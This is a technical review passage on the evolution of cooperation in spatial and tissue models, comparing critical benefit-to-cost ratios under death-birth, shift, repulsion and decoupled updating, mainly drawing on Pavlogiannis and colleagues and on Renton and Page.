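They also found that triangles help in the one-group model, where weak selection predicts no effect. With very little noise, a cooperator beats a neighbouring defector if its group has enough more cooperators than the defector's group to cover the cost. When b/c is above N, one more is enough, and cooperation thrives on any lattice. When b/c is slightly below N, the cooperator's group needs at least two more, and cooperators die out on a square lattice. On a triangular lattice, or a square one with diagonal neighbours, a cluster of cooperators can keep growing while lines of defectors cut into it, so the two types coexist.

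Under weak selection, the same copying rule gives a critical ratio of N on every large lattice, as it does for random groups. Cooperators can therefore survive below the weak-selection ratio when selection shapes their clusters. The two results also concern different outcomes. A lone cooperator may have little chance of taking over a population in which many initial cooperators would survive for a very long time.

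In the simulations of *Cooperation in regular lattices*, letting players also join their neighbours' groups generally raises the share of cooperators, whereas in the death-birth theory it raises the critical ratio. The simulations use total payoffs, so a cooperator receives a return from every group it joins, and selection is stronger than in the one-group model. The square lattice also comes to support more cooperation than the kagome lattice, although the kagome lattice has the lower critical ratio under death-birth updating with weak selection. The studies differ in both update rule and strength of selection, so the simulations alone can't show which difference causes the reversal.

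*Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2009) found that the effect of noise does not depend on the type of lattice when players meet in groups. It contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, where, with hardly any noise, cooperators die out on lattices without overlapping triangles and thrive on lattices with them.

### When a lower critical ratio is not better

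Even under weak selection, ranking networks by their critical benefit-to-cost ratios can be misleading. McAvoy and Allen give an example of two irregular networks, each with 50 individuals playing the donation game under death-birth updating. Cooperation becomes beneficial at a lower ratio on the first network than on the second. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, cooperation is beneficial on both, but selection raises a lone cooperator's fixation probability more on the second.

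This is possible because the change in fixation probability is a straight line when plotted against the benefit, and the critical ratio gives only the point where that line crosses zero. On networks with unequal numbers of neighbours, both the slope and the starting point can vary, so the lines for two networks may cross.

For the linear public goods game with one group per player, this can't happen between two networks of the same size if, within each network, every player has the same number of neighbours. With no benefit, a lone cooperator is equally disadvantaged on both under death-birth, so the network with the lower critical ratio also has the steeper line. At b = 5 and c = 1 in a population of 100, with δ = 0.001, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of 1.046% on a square lattice and 1.017% on a hexagonal one, and the gap widens as the benefit grows.

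## Global updating in two dimensions

On a large ring, the shift rule lowers the critical ratio for the linear game to 1. This is partly because individuals can only move along the ring, so a shift never splits a block of cooperators. On a grid, a shift can split a block, because one row can move while the rows beside it stay still.

A three-by-three block of cooperators on a square lattice of defectors has 12 contacts with defectors. If a defector just to the left of the block reproduces, one just to the right dies, and the path between them runs through the middle row, everyone on the path moves one place to the right. The middle row is then out of line with the other two. There are still nine cooperators, but they now have 16 contacts with defectors, and each contact lets a defector benefit from a cooperator. Further shifts can break the block into pieces.

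Allen and Nowak introduced the shift rule on the ring and also tried it on a grid, shifting individuals along a randomly chosen shortest path from the birth to the death. Pavlogiannis and colleagues report that the grid version did not favour cooperation even at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, the threshold for death-birth updating on a large square lattice.

### Repulsion between unlike cells

Pavlogiannis and colleagues looked for a way to choose paths that would keep clusters together. They used the donation game on a grid that wraps around, and averaged each player's payoff over its four neighbours. Births and deaths followed the shift rule, which moves everyone on a path towards the gap that the death leaves.

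They add a repulsive force between cells of different types. Moving a cell into a neighbour's place meets a resistance of 1 if the two cells are of the same type and α ≥ 1 if they are of different types. The resistance of a path is the sum over its steps. In the example above, the path through the middle row has four steps, two of which cross the edge of the block, so its resistance is 2 + 2α. The shortest path around the block takes eight steps, all among defectors, so its resistance is 8. The path around the block therefore has the lower resistance when α > 3.

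They tested two ways of choosing a path:

- Under the least-resistance rule, the path is a random one among those with the lowest total resistance.
- Under the stepwise rule, each step leads to a neighbouring position with a lower remaining resistance to the gap. The lower that resistance, the more likely the step.

They first simulated strong selection, setting fitness to 2 plus the average payoff, and the cost to 1. With enough repulsion, cooperation was favoured at ratios below 4 under both rules, and the stepwise rule needed less repulsion and a smaller benefit. Death-birth updating and shifting without repulsion favoured defection on the same small and medium-sized grids. These simulations compare ρC with ρD, so they show when cooperation is favoured, but under strong selection it need not also be beneficial.

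Simulations on a grid of 625 cells showed why repulsion helps. As α increased, cooperators formed fewer and larger clusters, and each cooperator had more cooperating neighbours. The difference was greatest when cooperators were in the minority.

Under weak selection, the fixation probabilities are too close to the neutral value to estimate by counting successful invasions. Pavlogiannis and colleagues instead used a formula for the critical ratio, (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), which holds under global updating when payoffs affect only births or only deaths. Here σ measures how often cooperators have cooperators rather than defectors as neighbours when the game has no effect on fitness. To calculate it, they ran long neutral simulations and counted cooperators' contacts with cooperators and with defectors, weighting each moment by the number of defectors. They then divided the first total by the second.

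The table gives their estimates of the critical ratio for the donation game, with no repulsion (α = 1) and with infinite repulsion. The last column gives the exact ratio for death-birth updating on a grid of the same size, from the formula k(Z − 2)/(Z − 2k).

| Grid | No repulsion | Least-resistance rule, infinite repulsion | Stepwise rule, infinite repulsion | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
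| 10 × 10 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.26 |
| 14 × 14 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.13 |
| 18 × 18 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 4.08 |
| 20 × 20 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 4.06 |

Without repulsion, the critical ratio rises with the size of the grid, probably because the paths get longer. In the time it takes for each cell to die once on average, a cell is moved about four times on the smallest grid and about nine times on the largest. More movement brings the population closer to a well-mixed one, in which cooperation cannot succeed in the donation game, however large the benefit.

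With infinite repulsion, cooperation under the stepwise rule needs a smaller benefit on larger grids, as it does under the shift rule on a ring. The least-resistance rule does only slightly better than death-birth updating. Repulsion alone therefore does not guarantee a low critical ratio, which also depends heavily on how cells choose their path.

The estimates are approximate. Each took a billion simulated steps, and the whole set took about four weeks of computing. The method also assumes that the mutation rate times the population size is far below 1, but on the largest grid it is 0.4.

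For the linear public goods game in groups of five, the three ratios on the largest grid correspond to b/c of 3.6, 2.5 and 1.2, compared with about 5 for random groups. Global updating on a grid therefore helps cooperators even without repulsion, but less than death-birth updating does.

In *Evolution of cooperation in an epithelium*, Renton and Page (2019) object that the repulsion model depends on "somewhat artificial preferential sorting". A mutation that makes a cell secrete a growth factor need not change how the cell pushes against its neighbours. They studied a sheet of cells in which the forces between cells do not depend on cell type.

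### A sheet of moving cells

In the tissue model, the Voronoi tessellation of the moving cell centres determines which cells are neighbours. The sheet wraps around like the grid.

Neighbouring cells act on each other as if a spring connected their centres. If the centres are a distance d apart, the force is μ(d − s), where μ is the stiffness of the spring and s is its natural length, one cell diameter. The force pulls the cells together if d is greater than s and pushes them apart if d is smaller.

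Cells move through a very viscous environment, so their momentum is negligible and a cell's velocity is the total force on it divided by a drag coefficient, η. Renton and Page set μ to 50 and η to 1, with time in hours, and move the cells in steps of 0.005 hours, or 18 seconds. If two cells are 0.9 diameters apart, each pushes the other with a force of 5, which moves it 0.025 diameters in one step. An isolated pair would therefore correct half of the error in its spacing in one step.

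When a cell divides, two daughter centres replace its own. They start 0.1 diameters apart in a random direction, and the natural length of the spring between them grows to one diameter over an hour, so the daughters push their neighbours aside gradually. When a cell dies, its centre disappears, the polygons around it expand to cover the gap, and the forces draw the neighbouring cells in.

Under the decoupled rule, a division and a death happen at the same moment, wherever the two cells are. If the same cell is chosen for both, it leaves a single offspring. Each cell dies once every 12 hours on average, so a sheet of 100 cells has one division and one death about every seven minutes.

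A simulation repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the tessellation to find each cell's neighbours.
2. Calculate the forces and move the cells.
3. With a probability of about 4%, carry out a division and a death, using the payoffs that the current neighbours give.

Each division and death rearranges only the cells nearby. The cells between a division and a death do not have to shift, so the sheet can combine global updating with clusters that mostly stay together. Renton chose the tissue model partly for this reason. In the simplest grid models of tissue, a dividing cell pushes a whole line of cells along, which can change which cells are neighbours far from the division.

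Renton and Page do not claim that births and deaths are fully independent in a real epithelium, since crowding can push cells out of the sheet. The decoupled rule is the opposite extreme from the birth-death and death-birth rules.

### Cooperation in the tissue model

Renton and Page used the donation game, which they call the additive prisoner's dilemma, and averaged payoffs over a cell's neighbours. Each cell earns b times the share of its neighbours that cooperate, and cooperators lose c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator with four cooperators among its six neighbours earns 1, the same as a defector with two cooperating neighbours.

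They simulated a sheet of 100 cells, with c = 1 and selection strength δ = 0.025. Each run began with all defectors on a hexagonal lattice. Once the sheet had settled into a steady pattern of movement, one random cell became a cooperator, and the run continued until only one type was left.

They define the critical ratio as the point at which ρC equals 1/Z, while Pavlogiannis and colleagues use the point at which ρC equals ρD. In the donation game, R + P = S + T, so under weak selection cooperation becomes favoured and beneficial at the same ratio. The two studies' results can therefore be compared, and each critical ratio applies to both measures of success.

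For comparison, Renton and Page calculated the critical ratio on two fixed networks of 100 cells with death-birth updating. One was a hexagonal lattice, and the other was an irregular network taken from the tessellation at one moment.

| Population | Update rule | Critical ratio, theory | Critical ratio, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hexagonal lattice | Death-birth | 6.68 | 6.67 |
| Fixed irregular network | Death-birth | 6.69 | 6.74 |
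| Tissue model | Decoupled | 2.78 | 2.83 |
| Tissue model | Death-birth | – | 7.26 |

The critical ratio in the tissue model with decoupled updating is less than half that on the fixed networks. It is also below 4, the death-birth threshold on a large square lattice, even though cells in a sheet have more neighbours.

The irregular shapes of the cells make almost no difference. Renton repeated the calculation for five more frozen networks and could not tell the results apart. Adding up payoffs instead of averaging them could make irregularity matter more, because cells with many neighbours would then take part in more games. Renton and Page expect the effect to be small, since the number of neighbours varies little from cell to cell.

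For the linear public goods game in groups of seven, 2.8 corresponds to a b/c of about 2.2 under the conversion formula for lattices, compared with 3.7 for the fixed hexagonal lattice under death-birth updating.

### The update rule or movement?

In the tissue model, unlike on a fixed lattice, births and deaths are independent, and cells can move and change neighbours. These differences could explain the model's low critical ratio, and Renton and Page ran two further sets of simulations to separate their effects.

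In the first, they changed only the tissue model's update rule, from decoupled to death-birth, and kept the forces, tessellation and cell movement the same. The critical ratio rose from 2.8 to 7.3. Both versions include movement and irregular cell shapes, so these cannot produce the low ratio on their own.

As on the ring, the cause is that births in the interior of a cluster can also enlarge it under the decoupled rule. This requires cooperators to form clusters in a moving sheet. To check that they do, Renton counted pairs of neighbouring cells in 50 simulated invasions and compared the counts with those found when the same number of cooperators were placed at random. At every stage of the invasion, there were more pairs of two cooperators than chance would produce and fewer pairs of a cooperator and a defector.

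The second set of simulations used death-birth updating and added movement to the fixed hexagonal lattice. At each step, with probability m, a random cell swapped places with one of its neighbours. Renton and Page varied m from 0 to 1. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over fell as m rose, because swapping mixes cooperators with defectors.

Krieger, McAvoy and Nowak (2017), in *Effects of motion in structured populations*, prove a related result for mutants whose fitness doesn't depend on their neighbours. On a ring, swapping individuals weakens selection under death-birth updating and under any mixture of death-birth and birth-death rules.

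Swapping only roughly imitates movement in the tissue model. Cells in the sheet move in response to nearby divisions and deaths, whereas swapped cells exchange places whether or not anything has pushed them. Renton and Page also tested swapping only with death-birth updating. The simulations therefore make it unlikely that movement itself helps cooperators, but they do not measure its effect under the decoupled rule, where some movement is needed to fill the gaps left by deaths.

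Renton and Page suggest that movement may also explain why the death-birth ratio is higher in the tissue model (7.3) than on the fixed lattice (6.7). The evidence for this is weaker. Each simulated probability in the tissue model comes from 10,000 runs, so a value near 1% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. On the hexagonal lattice, moving b/c from 6.7 to 7.3 changes the fixation probability by about the same amount. Fitting a line through several points reduces the error, but chance could still explain part of the difference between 6.7 and 7.3. The difference between 2.8 and 7.3 is far too large to be due to chance.

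### Predicting the ratio from neutral clones

In the tissue model, the same number of cooperators can form many different shapes. Renton and Page therefore approximate the fixation probability by replacing the payoffs at each stage with their averages over many neutral simulations.

These simulations track clones, groups of cells descended from a single ancestor. A clone of n cells represents n cooperators in a sheet of defectors. For each n, Λₙ is the average share of a cooperator's neighbours that are cooperators, calculated from at least 5,000 observations.

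Cooperators make up a share n/Z of the whole population. If they have more cooperating neighbours than that, defectors must have fewer. The difference between the two types' shares of cooperating neighbours is

aₙ = (Λₙ − n/Z)/(1 − n/Z).

This difference measures assortment at stage n. A cooperator's average payoff is then higher than a defector's by b·aₙ − c. Let A be the average of aₙ over the whole invasion, with the stage of n cooperators given the weight Z − n, as in the general condition for cooperation to be beneficial. Renton and Page's formula for the fixation probability can then be written as

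ρC ≈ 1/Z + δ × (Z − 1)/(2Z) × (bA − c).

Cooperation is beneficial when bA is greater than c, so the critical b/c ratio is 1/A. For the sheet of 100 cells, this ratio is 2.78, so A is 0.36. This means that, averaged over an invasion, the share of cooperators among a cell's neighbours is 36 percentage points higher for a cooperator than for a defector.

The formula that Pavlogiannis and colleagues use is equivalent when mutations are rare, so their ratios can also be turned into values of A. For populations of 100, these are roughly:

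- 0.14 on a grid without repulsion
- 0.25 on a grid with infinite repulsion and the least-resistance rule
- 0.36 in the tissue model
- 0.50 on a grid with infinite repulsion and the stepwise rule
- 0.90 on a ring with the shift rule

In a well-mixed population, A is slightly below zero because a cell cannot be its own neighbour. Under global updating, population structure affects the critical ratio for the donation game only by changing how strongly cooperators cluster. Clusters hold together better in the tissue model than on a grid where cells are shifted along random paths, but not nearly as well as on a ring.

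Renton and Page compared the formula with simulations. The formula predicts a critical ratio of 2.78, very close to the simulated 2.83. The predicted and simulated fixation probabilities agree reasonably well for b between 2 and 3.5, but the formula is not accurate outside this range. At b = 3.5, it gives a fixation probability of 1.32%.

The formula holds only when selection has a small effect. With δ = 0.025 and 100 cells, the effect is small only near the critical ratio, where the cost and the benefit almost cancel. At b = 0, the formula gives a fixation probability of −0.24%, which is impossible. A cooperator's fitness is then 2.5% below a defector's, and the exact probability is 0.22%. The formula for death-birth updating on fixed networks has the same problem and fits the simulations well only for b above about 4.

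### Stiffer tissue, stronger selection and other games

Renton used the clone method to test whether spring stiffness affects the result. Making the springs up to five times stiffer raised the critical ratio only slightly above 2.78. Softer springs lowered it, and also made the number of neighbours vary more from cell to cell. Renton could not tell whether this variation or slower cell movement caused the lower ratio. With the softest springs, the cells rearrange too slowly to be realistic. At every stiffness, the critical ratio stayed far below the one for death-birth updating.

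Strong selection has a larger effect. Renton simulated it with exponential fitness, which can't become negative. Raising the selection strength δ from 0.025 to about 0.2 increased a lone cooperator's chance of taking over at every benefit-to-cost ratio tested. Raising δ further reduced the chance, and at δ = 2 the chance was below the neutral 1% at every ratio tested. The tissue model with decoupled updating kept its advantage over the hexagonal lattice with death-birth updating at intermediate strengths of selection, but under very strong selection, cooperators could not invade either population.

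The first few steps of the invasion explain this. A lone cooperator bears the cost and has no cooperating neighbours, while the defectors next to it receive a benefit. With δ = 2 and b = 7, the cooperator is about eleven times as likely to die in the next step as to divide. A large cluster of cooperators would do very well, but a single cell almost never grows into one.

Under weak selection, the critical ratio t for the donation game also determines when cooperation is favoured in other two-player games. The condition is σR + S > T + σP, where σ = (t + 1)/(t − 1). The value of σ is 1 in a large well-mixed population, 1.35 on the hexagonal lattice with death-birth updating, and 2.12 in the tissue model with decoupled updating.

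Renton compared these conditions for games with R = 1, P = 0, T between 0 and 2, and S between −1 and 1. In the tissue model with decoupled updating, cooperation was favoured in every snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. It was also favoured in every stag-hunt game, where the best reply is always to copy the other player, and in most prisoner's dilemmas. In these games cooperation can be favoured without being beneficial, because R + P need not equal S + T.

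The prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 is one of the exceptions. The shift rule favours cooperation in this game on a ring of 100, but the tissue model does not, since 2.12 × 3 (about 6.4) is less than 5 + 2.12 (about 7.1). For the tissue model to favour cooperation, σ would have to exceed 2.5, which corresponds to a critical ratio below 2.33 in the donation game.

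## Public goods games in the tissue model

The linear public goods game is a sum of two-player games, so the tissue model's pairwise ratio of 2.78 largely determines the game's critical ratio in that model. With S-shaped benefits, the outcome also depends on how cooperating neighbours are distributed among cooperators. Suppose a group of seven needs four cooperators to produce anything. If every cooperator has three cooperating neighbours, all of them receive the benefit. If half have six and half have none, the average is still three, but only half receive it.

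Renton and Page (2021) therefore measured how often a cell has each possible number of cooperating neighbours, not just the average share used in their earlier method. They applied the results to linear and S-shaped benefits in a sheet of 100 cells with decoupled updating.

### From neighbour counts to critical ratios

Renton and Page ran 500 simulations without selection. Each began with one marked cell, whose descendants inherited the mark, and continued to fixation. The marked cells stand for cooperators. The runs gave two sets of frequencies:

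- gₖ, the share of cells that have k neighbours
- fⱼ(n, k), the share of marked cells with k neighbours that have exactly j marked neighbours, when the sheet contains n marked cells

For example, seven marked cells on a hexagonal sheet might form a compact patch, with one cell in the middle and six around it. The middle cell has six marked neighbours and the others have three each, so this arrangement gives frequencies of 1/7 for j = 6 and 6/7 for j = 3. Seven cells can form many other shapes in the tissue, and f is the average over all arrangements.

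The same frequencies describe the defectors. Swapping marked and unmarked cells turns an unmarked cell with j marked neighbours, in a sheet with n marked cells, into a marked cell with k − j marked neighbours, in a sheet with Z − n marked cells. Without selection, the two situations are equally common. As a check, Renton and Page also counted the neighbours of unmarked cells directly and plotted both sets of frequencies.

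The condition for cooperation to be favoured uses a structure coefficient for each j and k, which is gₖ times the sum of fⱼ(n, k) over n from 1 to Z − 1. The calculation is the same as for a well-mixed population, but with measured frequencies in place of the probabilities of random draws.

The condition for cooperation to be beneficial uses double sums, which add up fⱼ(n, k) from n = 1 to n = m for each m from 1 to Z − 1, and then add up the results. With Z = 100, the frequency for n = 1 is counted 99 times and the frequency for n = 99 only once, so the double sum is another way of giving stage n the weight Z − n.

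The method is exact for a well-mixed population and for a ring with the shift rule, where n alone determines the frequencies. In the tissue it is an approximation, because two clones of the same size can have different shapes. Renton and Page also assume that cooperators and defectors have the same distribution of neighbour numbers at every stage. Their simulations support this assumption, except that neighbour numbers vary slightly less for a type with only a few cells.

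One set of 500 neutral runs is enough for any game with two strategies, but testing a prediction directly takes much more computation. For each benefit function and each value of b/c, Renton and Page ran 10,000 simulations from a single cooperator, and another 10,000 from a single defector when they tested whether cooperation was favoured. They set c = 1 and δ = 0.025, and took the critical ratio to be the point where the simulated probabilities crossed.

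The simulations are accurate enough to confirm that a critical ratio is near 2 rather than 7, but not to confirm its second decimal place. In the linear game, raising b by 1 increases the gap between ρC and ρD by about 1.1 percentage points. With 10,000 runs for each probability, the gap has a standard error of about 0.14 points, so simulations at a single value of b locate the critical ratio only to within about 0.13. Using several values of b reduces this error.

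### The linear game

For the linear game, the method gives a critical ratio of 2.22 in the tissue model, both for cooperation to be favoured and for it to be beneficial. The corresponding ratios for a well-mixed population are 7.35 with the tissue's group sizes and 7.45 with groups of exactly seven.

J is the average number of neighbours of a cell's own type. For groups of seven, J is 3.0 in the well-mixed population, and a ratio of 2.22 implies that J is about 4.1 in the tissue. About one extra neighbour of the same type therefore reduces the required benefit by 70%.

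The comparison between 2.22 and 7.35 does not separate the effect of the tissue's structure from the effect of global updating. Renton and Page also ran the tissue model with death-birth updating for two-player games, but they did not repeat this control for group games. The missing value can be estimated with the conversion formula for linear games on lattices. Their pairwise ratio for the tissue with death-birth updating was 7.26, which converts to 7 × 7.26/(6 + 7.26), or about 3.8. This estimate is calculated from their pairwise simulations and is not a published result.

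| Population of 100 cells, linear game | Update rule | Critical b/c | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of exactly seven | – | 7.45 | exact formula |
| Random groups, sizes as in the tissue | – | 7.35 | published calculation |
| Tissue model | Death-birth | about 3.8 | converted from 7.26 |
| Fixed hexagonal lattice | Death-birth | about 3.7 | converted from 6.68 |
| Tissue model | Decoupled | 2.22 | published calculation |

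The conversion formula assumes that every group has seven members, which is true only on average in the tissue. This seems to matter little, because the formula converts the pairwise ratio of 2.78 for decoupled updating into 2.22, the value that Renton and Page calculated from the neighbour counts. The conversion also shrinks errors in the pairwise simulations. If the true pairwise ratio were 6.8 or 7.7 instead of 7.26, the converted ratio would be 3.7 or 3.9.

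The estimate splits the fall from 7.35 to 2.22 into two parts. Playing with neighbours under death-birth updating lowers the ratio to about 3.8, and letting births and deaths happen anywhere in the same tissue lowers it further to 2.22. This supports Renton and Page's general conclusion that cooperation does best when cells interact locally but compete for offspring globally. The estimate applies only to the linear game, because other public goods games are not sums of two-player games.

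All these ratios are for cells that play only in their own group. Renton notes that adding the payoffs from the neighbours' groups would be a better model of social interactions than of cells, and could increase the effect of variation in group size.

### Why a midpoint of one half is best for being favoured

In a well-mixed population, the shape of the benefit does not affect when cooperation is favoured. In the tissue, when cooperation is favoured depends on both the steepness s of an S-shaped benefit and its midpoint h, where the curve is steepest.

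To see why, consider groups of seven. Let pⱼ be the share of cells that have j neighbours of their own type, averaged over all the stages of an invasion. It equals the structure coefficient σⱼ divided by Z − 1. Rearranging Renton and Page's condition, cooperation is favoured when c/b is below

p₆ + (p₅ − p₀)[β(6/7) − β(1/7)] + (p₄ − p₁)[β(5/7) − β(2/7)] + (p₃ − p₂)[β(4/7) − β(3/7)].

In a well-mixed population of 100, p₀ to p₅ are all 0.144, so every term after the first is zero. This leaves only p₆ = 0.134, whose inverse is 7.45. In the tissue, clones stay together, so cells more often have many neighbours of their own type than few. This makes the differences p₅ − p₀, p₄ − p₁ and p₃ − p₂ positive, and cooperation gains from each rise in the benefit curve that appears in the square brackets.

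The next table gives these rises for the linear game and for S-shaped benefits with s = 10.

| Rise in the benefit | Linear | h = 0.5 | h = 0.2 or 0.8 | h = 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1/7 to 6/7 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| From 2/7 to 5/7 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| From 3/7 to 4/7 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

All three rises are largest when the midpoint is one half, so the critical ratio is lowest there. Renton and Page prove this for any finite steepness, provided the structure coefficients increase with j up to k − 1. The critical ratio is also symmetric about one half, because rotating the curve with midpoint h by half a turn gives the curve with midpoint 1 − h and leaves each rise unchanged.

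Making the curve steeper therefore lowers the critical ratio if the midpoint is near one half and raises it if the midpoint is near 0 or 1. When the curve is steepest and either one cooperator is enough or all seven must cooperate, the three rises are zero and the critical ratio is 1/p₆. If all seven must cooperate, the benefit goes only to cooperators surrounded by cooperators, who are a share p₆ of all cooperators. If one is enough, everyone receives the benefit except defectors surrounded by defectors, who are on average a share p₆ of all defectors. In both games the cooperators' average advantage is b·p₆ − c.

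Renton and Page tested the predictions for s = 5 and s = 10. The simulated ratios were lowest at h = 0.5 and nearly symmetric about it, and they describe the fit as decent. At both steepnesses the predicted ratio varies by less than 1 across all values of h, so simulation error could easily hide small departures from the predicted curve.

They then compared the tissue model with decoupled updating, a fixed hexagonal lattice with death-birth updating, and a well-mixed population. For every steepness and midpoint they plotted, the critical ratio for cooperation to be favoured was lowest in the tissue, higher on the lattice and highest in the well-mixed population. The ratio was lowest at h = 0.5 on the lattice, as in the tissue.

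The lattice's position is less certain than the tissue's. Renton and Page took the lattice's structure coefficients from the pair approximation of Peña and colleagues, which underestimates the critical ratios of lattices. Correcting the error would widen the tissue's lead over the lattice. It could also raise the lattice's critical ratio above that of the well-mixed population when the curve is steep and h is close to 0 or 1, as in Peña and colleagues' simulations of the game in which one cooperator is enough.

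The advantage of a central midpoint disappears under death-birth updating when there are many more neighbours. Renton and Page plotted the approximate coefficients for networks with 5 to 80 neighbours. As the number of neighbours grows, more of the coefficients become equal, as in a well-mixed population, and the shape of the benefit matters less.

### Why a lower midpoint is best for being beneficial

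The critical ratio for cooperation to be beneficial is not symmetric about a midpoint of h = 0.5. When the curve is steep, the ratio is lowest near h = 0.35 and highest at h = 1. As the steepness s decreases, the minimum moves towards h = 0, and as s approaches 0, the ratio approaches the linear game's 2.2 for every h. Simulations at s = 1, 5 and 10 agreed well with these predictions.

In a well-mixed population, by contrast, the ratio rises from h = 0 to h = 1 if the curve is steep enough. The difference arises early in an invasion, the period that matters most for whether a mutation is beneficial. Early cooperators in a well-mixed population rarely meet one another, so they do best if a single cooperator can produce most of the benefit. In the tissue, early cooperators are usually neighbours, and a threshold of two or three cooperators excludes many of the defectors around them from the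 benefit.

A regular hexagonal sheet shows this for compact clusters. The table gives the number of cells that receive the benefit when a group of seven needs at least m cooperators.

| Cooperators needed, m | Cluster of 1 | Cluster of 3 | Cluster of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cooperator, 6 defectors | 3 cooperators, 9 defectors | 7 cooperators, 12 defectors |
| 2 | none | 3 cooperators, 3 defectors | 7 cooperators, 6 defectors |
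| 3 | none | 3 cooperators | 7 cooperators |
| 4 | none | none | 7 cooperators |
| 5 or more | none | none | 1 cooperator |

If one cooperator is enough, every defector that touches the cluster benefits. If three are needed, all the benefit stays within a cluster of three or more, but a lone cooperator gets nothing. If five or more are needed, only the central cell in a cluster of seven benefits. A very steep curve with a midpoint of 0.35 is close to the game with m = 3, because 0.35 of seven is 2.45. Real clones have less regular shapes, so the lowest ratio is a compromise between many cluster sizes and arrangements.

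A high midpoint makes cooperation much harder to establish, but this effect is far smaller in the tissue than in a well-mixed population. Renton and Page plot critical ratios of about 2 to 6 for the tissue, for steepnesses up to 50. For a well-mixed population of 100 with groups of seven, the formula for when cooperation is beneficial gives a critical ratio of 29.8 at s = 50 and h = 1.

Renton and Page compare the tissue model with the hexagonal lattice only on when cooperation is favoured. They compare the tissue only with the well-mixed population on when cooperation is beneficial, because structure coefficients do not generally determine this. The two conditions agree under weak selection in the linear game and in games with midpoint h = 0.5, so the ranking of tissue and lattice applies to both. For other midpoints, Renton and Page's results do not show how much global updating lowers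 the ratio at which cooperation becomes beneficial.

### Four regions

For a given steepness, one can plot both critical ratios against the midpoint h. The two lines cross at h = 0.5 and divide the plot into four regions.

| Region | Midpoint | Benefit-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial and favoured | any | above both lines |
| Beneficial only | below 0.5 | between the lines |
| Favoured only | above 0.5 | between the lines |
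| Neither | any | below both lines |

The tissue and the well-mixed population have the same four regions, but in the tissue they lie at much lower values of b/c. As the curve becomes less steep, the regions between the two lines shrink, and they disappear in the limit of the linear game.

The extra weight of the early stages explains which region lies above one half and which lies below. With a low midpoint, a cooperator makes the largest difference early in the invasion, and with a high midpoint it does so late, when most invasions have already failed.

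### The direction of selection

Renton and Page also calculated the direction of selection at every stage. Let T⁺(n) and T⁻(n) again be the probabilities that the number of cooperators rises or falls in one step. Their difference, which the paper calls the gradient of selection, is approximately

G(n) = δ × (n/Z) × (1 − n/Z) × Δ(n),

where Δ(n) is the cooperators' average payoff minus that of the defectors. When G(n) is positive, selection tends to increase the number of cooperators, and when it is negative, selection tends to reduce it. A number of cooperators at which G changes sign is a stable point if selection pushes the population towards it from both sides, and an unstable one if selection pushes the population away.

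Renton and Page find four regimes, which earlier studies had described for infinite well-mixed populations:

- **Dominance.** Selection pushes in the same direction at every stage, towards all cooperators or all defectors.
- **Coexistence.** Cooperators increase when rare and decrease when common, so there is a stable mixture.
- **Coordination.** Cooperators decrease when rare and increase when common, so there is an invasion barrier.
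- **Coexistence and coordination.** Cooperators decrease when rare, increase at intermediate numbers and decrease again when common. An invasion barrier separates a population of defectors from a stable mixture with a majority of cooperators.

Coexistence corresponds to the two-player snowdrift game and coordination to the stag hunt. The mixed regime has no two-player counterpart because it requires Δ(n) to change sign twice, and Δ(n) is linear in two-player games.

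A large well-mixed population with groups of seven and b/c = 8 can show all four regimes. The S-shaped benefits in the table have a steepness of 10.

| Benefit | Regime | Share of cooperators | Beneficial above | Favoured above | At b/c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Dominance | rises at every share | 7 | 7 | both |
| h = 0.2 | Coexistence | rises below 50%, falls above | 4.8 | 7 | both |
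| h = 0.5 | Coexistence and coordination | falls below 20%, rises from 20% to 80%, falls above | 7 | 7 | both |
| h = 0.8 | Coordination | falls below 50%, rises above | 12.7 | 7 | favoured only |

If b/c falls to 6, cooperation with h = 0.2 is still beneficial but no longer favoured, and the share of cooperators in the stable mixture drops from 50% to 43%. The regime therefore does not determine whether cooperation is favoured or beneficial.

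The same regimes appear at lower benefits in the tissue than in the well-mixed population. Renton and Page's plots of the gradient use values of b/c from 1.5 to 3.5 for the tissue and from 3 to 11 for the well-mixed population. In the mixed regime, the invasion barrier is much lower in the tissue, so a smaller clone can pass it, and the stable mixture contains far fewer defectors.

The labels are only approximate for the tissue, because G often changes sign an extra time very close to n = 0 or n = Z. Renton gives an example with h = 0.5 and s = 1, where the benefit is nearly linear. In the well-mixed population, selection opposes rare cooperators when b/c is low and favours them when it is high. In the tissue, selection opposes the rarest cooperators at every benefit plotted, even when it favours them once there are a few.

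This is because a lone cooperator has no cooperating neighbours, so it does no better in a tissue than in a well-mixed population. In the linear game it earns b/7 − c, which is more than the average defector earns only if b/c is above 7.45. At b/c = 3.5 on a hexagonal sheet, two touching cooperators still do slightly worse than the average defector, but three that all touch one another do better. The tissue's low critical ratio thus depends on some clones surviving the first few steps by chance.

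Renton and Page write that the population may stay near a stable mixture for a long time, but with their value of δ = 0.025 and 100 cells, selection towards the mixture is weak. In the example with h = 0.5 and b/c = 8, selection is strongest when half the cells are cooperators, and even there only about 50.5% of the changes in the number of cooperators are increases. Chance would soon carry so small a population past the mixture. The mixture could last far longer in a larger tissue or with stronger selection.

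### Fixed Voronoi networks

An earlier model has a similar cell arrangement but uses local updating. In *Cooperation among cancer cells as public goods games on Voronoi networks*, Archetti (2016) placed 1,000 cells at random points on a sphere, which has no edges, and connected those whose Voronoi polygons touch. The cells do not move. Each cell plays one public goods game with all cells within d steps of it, where d is the diffusion range of the growth factor. The benefit is S-shaped with a maximum of 1, so a cost of 0.2 corresponds to b/c = 5.

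The simulations start with 95% producers. At each step, a random cell compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour and switches to the neighbour's type if the neighbour earns more. In another version, the chance of switching is proportional to the payoff difference. Each run lasts 1,000 updates per cell, and Archetti averages the share of producers over the last 200 updates per cell and across ten runs.

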